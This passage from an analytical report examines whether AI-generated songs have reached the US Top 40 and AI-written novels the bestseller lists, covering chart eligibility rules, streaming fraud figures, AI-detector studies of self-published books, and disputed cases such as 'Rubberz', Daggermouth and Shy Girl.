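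Within days Fenix Flexin admitted using AI. He wrote in a reply to a fan that he had never denied using AI and had denied only that it was involved in the recording process, according to *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (Catlin, 2026) in Vice. He also defended AI as a tool like any other.

This leaves his own contribution unclear. He may have written some of the lyrics, and his voice may be in the final mix. If Medasin is right about how he made "Rubberz", the finished audio came mainly from Treblo and the song is AI-generated. The admission is vaguer than Medasin's account but doesn't contradict it, and the other evidence fits the account well. Stereogum called the song the first AI-generated hit on the Hot 100.

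"Rubberz" had climbed from an earlier best of number 63 to number 58 by the start of August, and it went no higher. When the song was at 63, the publicity firm Audible Treats claimed it was getting 1.2 million streams a day. That is about 8.4 million a week, but the firm didn't say how many came from the United States. The firm also listed the song at number 24 on rhythmic radio and first on the worldwide chart of Shazam, an app that identifies songs.

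"Heat Stick" rose for two months to number 58 on the Hot 100, which is good evidence that many people liked it. The rapper was already established, but his fame can't have helped very much, since the song was his first entry on any Billboard chart and opened at or near the bottom of the Hot 100. The argument over AI may have helped more, because people who read about it would have wanted to hear the song, but curiosity seldom keeps a bad song rising for that long.

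### Whether an AI song has reached the US Top 40

There is no public record of an AI-generated song in the US Top 40 up to early December 2026. If the milestone requires a place in the Top 40, AI has not met it. "Rubberz" reached number 58, 18 places short, and drew weeks of coverage, so an openly AI-generated song in the Top 40 would very likely have been noticed.

The rapper Tyga is a possible exception because he admitted using AI on the album *$tarface*. But he told interviewers that he did all the writing and vocals himself. If so, the songs are AI-assisted and would not count, whatever their chart positions. Fenix Flexin's denials are a reason to treat such statements with caution, though nobody has produced comparable evidence against Tyga.

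An undisclosed AI-made hit is harder to rule out, because outsiders can only count the cases that come to light. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports that nearly 40% of new releases were AI-generated or AI-assisted, and that submitters had labelled about a third of those as human-made. Most such tracks will never have an audience. But AI tools are also used in ordinary studio work, so it is very likely that some hits had undisclosed AI assistance, and at least possible that some were AI-generated without disclosure.

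A dance track called "I Run" might have reached the Hot 100 before "Rubberz". It earned enough points to chart in late 2025, but Billboard kept it off, according to the personal blog DJRobBlog. The producer said the female-sounding lead vocal was his own voice, heavily processed. The blog took the decision as a sign that Billboard wanted to keep the Hot 100 for human artists. But the song was also missing from streaming platforms at the time, and its team was trying to get it back, so a dispute over the recording could explain the decision equally well. Billboard's later treatment of "Rubberz" makes a general ban on AI songs look unlikely.

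### Charts that exclude AI songs

Since the summer of 2026, many of the world's official charts have been moving to exclude AI-generated songs. On 29 July, a coalition of record companies, including the three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) and independents such as BMG and Concord, proposed common rules for chart eligibility (Music Business Worldwide, *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*). The next day, the recording industry's international trade body, IFPI, adopted the rules for the charts it runs (IFPI, 2026).

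Under the IFPI principles, a chart must leave out a song made with generative AI if there is reason to believe it fails any of six conditions. The song must be substantially human-made, and the AI service must be lawful and properly authorised. There must be no concern that someone has manipulated the song's streams or chart position. The song must also comply with copyright and personality law, its release must not breach the AI service's terms, and listeners must be told about the use of AI where the law or industry standards require it.

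An authorisation requirement could exclude a song because of an unresolved lawsuit against the maker of the AI tool, regardless of how much a person contributed to the song. The major labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. ArtistDirect reports that Warner has since settled with both companies and Universal with Udio.

IFPI has applied the principles to charts in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working with national bodies to extend them to 24 more countries, including Germany, France and South Korea. The list does not include the United States or the United Kingdom. In South Korea, the plan covers the official Circle Chart but not the chart run by Melon, the country's largest platform, so a song like MEOMURU's could top Melon's chart and be left off the official one.

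Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* pointed out that nobody has yet fully defined "substantially human made". Australia has gone furthest towards a definition. ARIA (2026) barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts from 31 August. It uses an industry labelling standard from July that counts a track as AI-generated if AI created all or the main creative elements, according to DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026). McGuirk adds a more concrete test, that people must have written the song and performed the lead vocal and the main instruments. According to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?*, AI backing vocals behind a human lead could still be acceptable.

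The "Like a Prayer" version would fail ARIA's test because of its AI vocals. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" would also fail because its lead vocal is AI-generated, even though people wrote the song. ARIA can remove a song retrospectively and take back a number one award, but artists can appeal with evidence of how they made the recording.

There are reasonable arguments for such rules. Fraudsters use AI tracks to collect royalties from fake streams, and a chart full of those tracks would not reflect what people enjoy. The labels also have a commercial interest in the rules, since every AI song on a chart takes a place that one of their artists could have had.

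These rules make forecasts harder to grade because they exclude the kind of song that the Top 40 milestone requires. Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, notes that the "AI-Generated" label would automatically disqualify a track. If Billboard adopted the same rule, AI could meet the milestone on the placement reading only through a mistake or a lie. An AI song could be the most popular in the country and still not appear on the chart. The rule would also give artists a strong reason to hide their use of AI, so some AI songs might chart as human ones.

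### Billboard's position

So far Billboard has not adopted such a rule. It told ABC News in 2025 that it knew "Walk My Walk" was AI-generated, and pointed to its own reporting on at least five other AI acts that had charted. In *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW*, Saving Country Music complained that the company was letting AI onto its charts without addressing the issue directly, and suggested a ban, a separate chart or clear labels.

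Billboard tries to identify AI songs by checking artists' official pages, running songs through Deezer's detector and contacting the creators, according to One More Shot AI's *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts*. Luminate, which supplies much of Billboard's data, announced around the time of ARIA's decision that it could flag AI-generated songs and artists, with customers due to get the labels later in 2026. RouteNote stressed that this was not a ban by Billboard, though it would make one easier to enforce.

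"Rubberz" kept its place through the dispute, so the Hot 100 was probably still open to AI-generated songs in the summer of 2026. The lack of a Top 40 entry by then is therefore evidence of how popular AI songs were with the American public. If Billboard changes its policy, later absences will be much weaker evidence. Anyone with access to Luminate's figures for a song's streams, sales and radio play could then still estimate where it would have ranked.

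### What people ordinarily listen to

People play less AI music than a few hits suggest. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. The earlier figure was about 44%, which News Radio KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music 'stealing' the charts* repeated in August 2026 but described as a share of downloads. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams on Deezer.

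Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically bots playing songs to earn royalties. If the same rate held in 2026, real listening to such tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

The gap between uploads and streams looks larger than it should for two reasons. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so fewer people come across them. Upload figures also cover only new music, while streaming figures include decades of older songs that people already know, and most new songs by humans attract few listeners too. However, Deezer's figures cover only the fully AI-generated tracks it detects, so they might leave out songs with AI vocals and human songwriting, like MEOMURU's. These mixed songs have so far done best with the public.

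## AI-written fiction and the bestseller lists

No AI-generated novel is known to have appeared on a New York Times fiction list as of early December 2026. This is hardly surprising, since researchers in 2016 expected that milestone around mid-century. But one may have gone undetected, because AI text is already common in self-published fiction and authors rarely admit to using it. One novel that topped another bestseller list in 2026 is strongly suspected of containing AI text.

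### How a book gets onto the list

The New York Times ranks books by their sales, but outsiders can't reproduce the ranking. According to the official description, quoted in Matesic's *How Does the New York Times Bestseller List Work?*, vendors confidentially report their weekly unit sales from tens of thousands of stores. The newspaper doesn't name the stores because, according to an article reposted by beSpacific, it wants to protect booksellers from pressure and stop people from gaming the lists. It also aims to count individual purchases rather than bulk orders by organisations.

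In an interview broadcast by New England Public Media (2026), Patrick Healy, an editor at the newspaper, acknowledged that people try to influence their ranking. He said staff analyse the reports because they want the lists to show "organic demand". A place on the list therefore reflects sales and some editorial judgement about which sales to trust.

A book's place on a bestseller list also depends on much besides the text. To sell well in thousands of shops, a book needs a publisher that can get copies into them, and it helps if readers already know the author. The Publishers Weekly hardcover list in WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026) includes James Patterson, Ann Patchett and Colson Whitehead, who were all famous long before their latest books.

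Newer authors often build a following online first. In a story that Publishers Weekly's *Night Shifter* (2026) treats as familiar, a fantasy romance author becomes popular on BookTok, TikTok's book community, and a traditional publisher buys the series. *The Best-Seller List as Marketing Tool and Historical Fiction* points out that bestseller lists then help sell the books on them. An unknown author with no publisher could have a model write an excellent novel and still not come close to making the list.

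### How much AI text is already on sale

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues provide the best measurement in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026). They took a random sample of self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026 and matched 14,419 of them to daily sales figures from a major publisher. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

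The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It splits the text into short windows and labels each one. A book's score is

score = 100 × (windows not labelled human-written) / (all windows).

About 63% of the books scored zero, 17% scored up to 25, and 20% scored above 25, the study's threshold for substantial AI text. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'They're likely to get squeezed'* that 2,168 books scored above 50 and nearly 1,000 above 90. Since the score counts every window not labelled human-written, it may include passages that a person wrote and a model polished.

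In an evaluation on 566,745 texts, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. If the first rate applies to each window and a novel has 300 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm in a wholly human novel is

1 − (1 − 0.0004)^300 ≈ 11%.

Many of the books with low scores could therefore be false alarms. Scores above 25 are unlikely to come from random errors, which would almost never affect 75 windows out of 300. The main risk is that errors cluster, for example if an author's style triggers false positives on page after page. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) also warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text, so the published error rates may not hold for a draft that a person has heavily rewritten.

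Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales. Per title, they sold roughly half as many copies as books with no detected AI text. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year.

That is a lot for a self-published novel, but bestseller lists rank books by weekly sales, and it averages only about 1,550 copies a week. For comparison, the book that topped the Publishers Weekly hardcover list in February 2026 sold almost 10,000 more print copies in its first week than the previous book in its series.

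### *Daggermouth*

The closest thing to a known case is *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe about a president's son and the assassin hired to kill him. Wolfe first published it as a Kindle e-book. Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for it and its sequel in February 2026, according to *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*, Annabaa's Arabic translation of an article in The Atlantic. By the time of the article, the novel had spent months on USA Today's bestseller list.

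The hardcover came out in late July. It entered the independent bookshops' list at number 10 (Authorlink, *The Indie Bestsellers List*, 2026) and reached number one on the Publishers Weekly hardcover fiction list in August. Its British publisher, Pan Macmillan, advertises it as an instant Sunday Times bestseller.

The suspicion comes from the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The paper names no titles, but The Atlantic reported that *Daggermouth* was the most popular book flagged in the study. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026), the novel scored about 60%. The computer scientist Mohit Iyyer told The Atlantic that such a score was "almost statistically impossible" for a book written entirely by a human. Wolfe denies using AI, and the magazine said there was no definitive proof.

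Iyyer is right if the detector's errors are random. Many BookTok reviewers replied that the software is unreliable and that familiar plots are part of the genre's appeal. Genre conventions alone are a poor explanation for the score, since most of the romance and fantasy novels in the study's sample presumably follow them too, and 63% of the whole sample had no flagged windows. An unusual personal style or heavy use of editing software would be harder to rule out. The score is also for the self-published version, which Simon & Schuster's editors may have changed.

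*Daggermouth* can't settle the forecast, whether or not it also made the New York Times list, because the bestseller milestone requires AI to write the novel and nobody has established that AI wrote any of this one.

### Books that lost their publishers

Mia Ballard published her horror novel *Shy Girl* independently in February 2025, and Hachette released it in Britain that autumn. Readers complained for months about nonsensical metaphors and repetitive phrasing. In March 2026 the New York Times approached Hachette with evidence of AI use, and the publisher then cancelled the American edition (Somers 2026, *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*). It also withdrew the book in Britain. The New York Times thought this was probably the first time a major publisher had pulled a commercial novel over evidence of AI use, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’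 of AI books*.

How much of *Shy Girl* a human wrote is still disputed. Pangram's founder, Max Spero, found that 78% of the text appeared to be AI-generated, according to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*. Ballard denies using AI, and one BookTok reviewer recalled her saying that an editor had put AI text into the book.

If Spero's figure is roughly right, a mostly AI-generated novel was good enough for one of the world's largest publishers to buy. That is some evidence for the feasibility reading, but getting published is much easier than reaching the bestseller list. Even before the cancellation, Publishers Weekly's review had called the novel "lackluster", according to the magazine's article *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026).

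Readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a romance by Lena McDonald, found a chatbot's reply in the middle of a scene, according to 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels*. In the reply, the chatbot said it had rewritten the passage to be closer to the style of another author, J. Bree. This shows that McDonald or someone else used AI on that passage, but not how much of the rest of the book came from a model.

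### Novels by the hundred

Some authors talk publicly about using AI but don't always tell their readers. Coral Hart is a pseudonym of a romance writer who teaches courses on writing with AI. She published more than 200 novels under 21 other pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, according to press reports cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. That is about 250 copies per novel. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* reports that she earned six figures, so a writer can earn that much without any single book coming close to a bestseller list.

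By November 2026 Hart's total had reached 370, and she was advising other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). AI lets one person do work that used to require a team. Hart told The Guardian that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish at least once a month, and that some of them employ more than a dozen ghostwriters (summarised in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions*, 2026).

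Her method involves more than a single prompt:

1. She chooses a program that will write the book. Some refuse explicit scenes. Others, such as Grok and NovelAI, write them but often without emotional nuance, as Climateer Invest's *A.I. Use Case* (2026) relates.
2. She recommends giving the model detailed instructions, including a list of sexual preferences, according to dev.ua.
3. She also recommends a list of words that the model must avoid, because it would otherwise overuse them.
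4. She then tries to liven up the clunky prose.

Hart produces several novels a week, so she can't spend long on the last step. Other authors give themselves a larger role. The novelist Rachelle Ayala, who has written several guides to writing with AI, described the process to The Creative Penn (2024) as discovering a story with the machine, guided by the author's vision and voice. A novel written that way might well be AI-assisted, while most of Hart's are probably AI-generated.

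### What Amazon and publishers allow

Amazon permits AI-generated books, but Rogelberg reports that the company requires self-publishing authors to disclose AI-generated text and limits them to three new titles a day. That limit still allows more than a thousand books a year, so it would not have restricted Hart. None of the 14,419 books in the study carried a disclosure that buyers could see, so their authors either broke the rule or told only Amazon. Outside the study, Future Fiction Press, which produces only AI-generated novels, puts a disclaimer on each book's Amazon page.

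Traditional publishers seem to be deciding case by case. Hachette acted after journalists contacted it. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its spring 2027 edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien on the grounds that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship. But Simon & Schuster released *Daggermouth*, whose author still denies the allegation.

Authors may increasingly have to prove that they wrote their own books. After reports that an agent had dropped *Wild Horse Country* over suspected AI use, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that the work was hers, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

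### Why no AI bestseller is known

One possible explanation is that models can't yet write a good enough novel, and the Amazon sales figures partly support this. None of the books disclosed AI use, so prejudice against AI labels can't explain why those with substantial AI text sold so poorly. Readers may have noticed the style or found the books dull.

But poor average sales reflect how people use the models more than what the models can do. Someone who publishes several novels a week will release many weak ones, and one good book is enough to reach the milestone. The successful AI books also suggest that a bestseller doesn't have to be very original. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book consisted of rare phrases that already appeared in a few other books. The average was 41.6% for top-selling genre books with substantial AI text, 37.2% for those with no detected AI text,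 and 19.1% for prize-winning or nominated literary fiction.

The other explanation is that publishers, shops and readers reject books they know to be AI-written. Hachette and Rowohlt both did, and a book has much less chance of reaching the list once its publisher drops it. Elizabeth Ann West, a co-founder of Future Fiction Press, told the New York Times that a book with hidden AI "sells just fine". West has a commercial interest in AI fiction, but the remark fits the experiments in which readers preferred whatever they believed a human had written. *Daggermouth*'s success after the allegations is weak evidence against this explanation, because the fans who defended the book argued that a human had written it.

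People's rejection of AI-written fiction probably explains why no openly AI-generated novel has become a bestseller, but it doesn't show that one would succeed if people accepted it. A novel written with the models of late 2026 has also had little time to reach the shops. *Daggermouth* already had a large audience, and it still took about five months to get from the Simon & Schuster deal to the hardcover.

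### A bestseller nobody knows about

If the milestone only requires a place on the list, an author who concealed their use of AI could meet it without anyone noticing. The author could generate a draft, revise it, publish it as an e-book and build a following. A publisher could then buy the book, and its editors would remove more of the odd phrasing. If enough people bought it, it would make the list. The official description of the New York Times rankings covers sales and mentions no check on who wrote a book, whereas many music charts have adopted rules for AI songs.

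Publishers already recruit from the part of the market where AI text is common. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that traditional houses have picked up a few of the books in their sample. Among the top 5% of books by early sales, 10% had substantial AI text. If publishers chose ten books at random from that group, the chance that at least one had substantial AI text would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

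Publishers don't choose manuscripts at random, and some may check them more carefully since *Shy Girl*. A book with substantial AI text can still be mostly human-written, and few of the novels publishers buy become bestsellers. Even so, a partly AI-written novel has quite possibly been on the list already, though it is somewhat less likely that a mainly AI-written one has.

This would be difficult to find out, because a high detector score can justify suspicion but an author can deny it, as Wolfe has. The clearest evidence would be a confession, a leftover prompt or the author's chat history, and an author who followed Hart's advice would reveal none of these.
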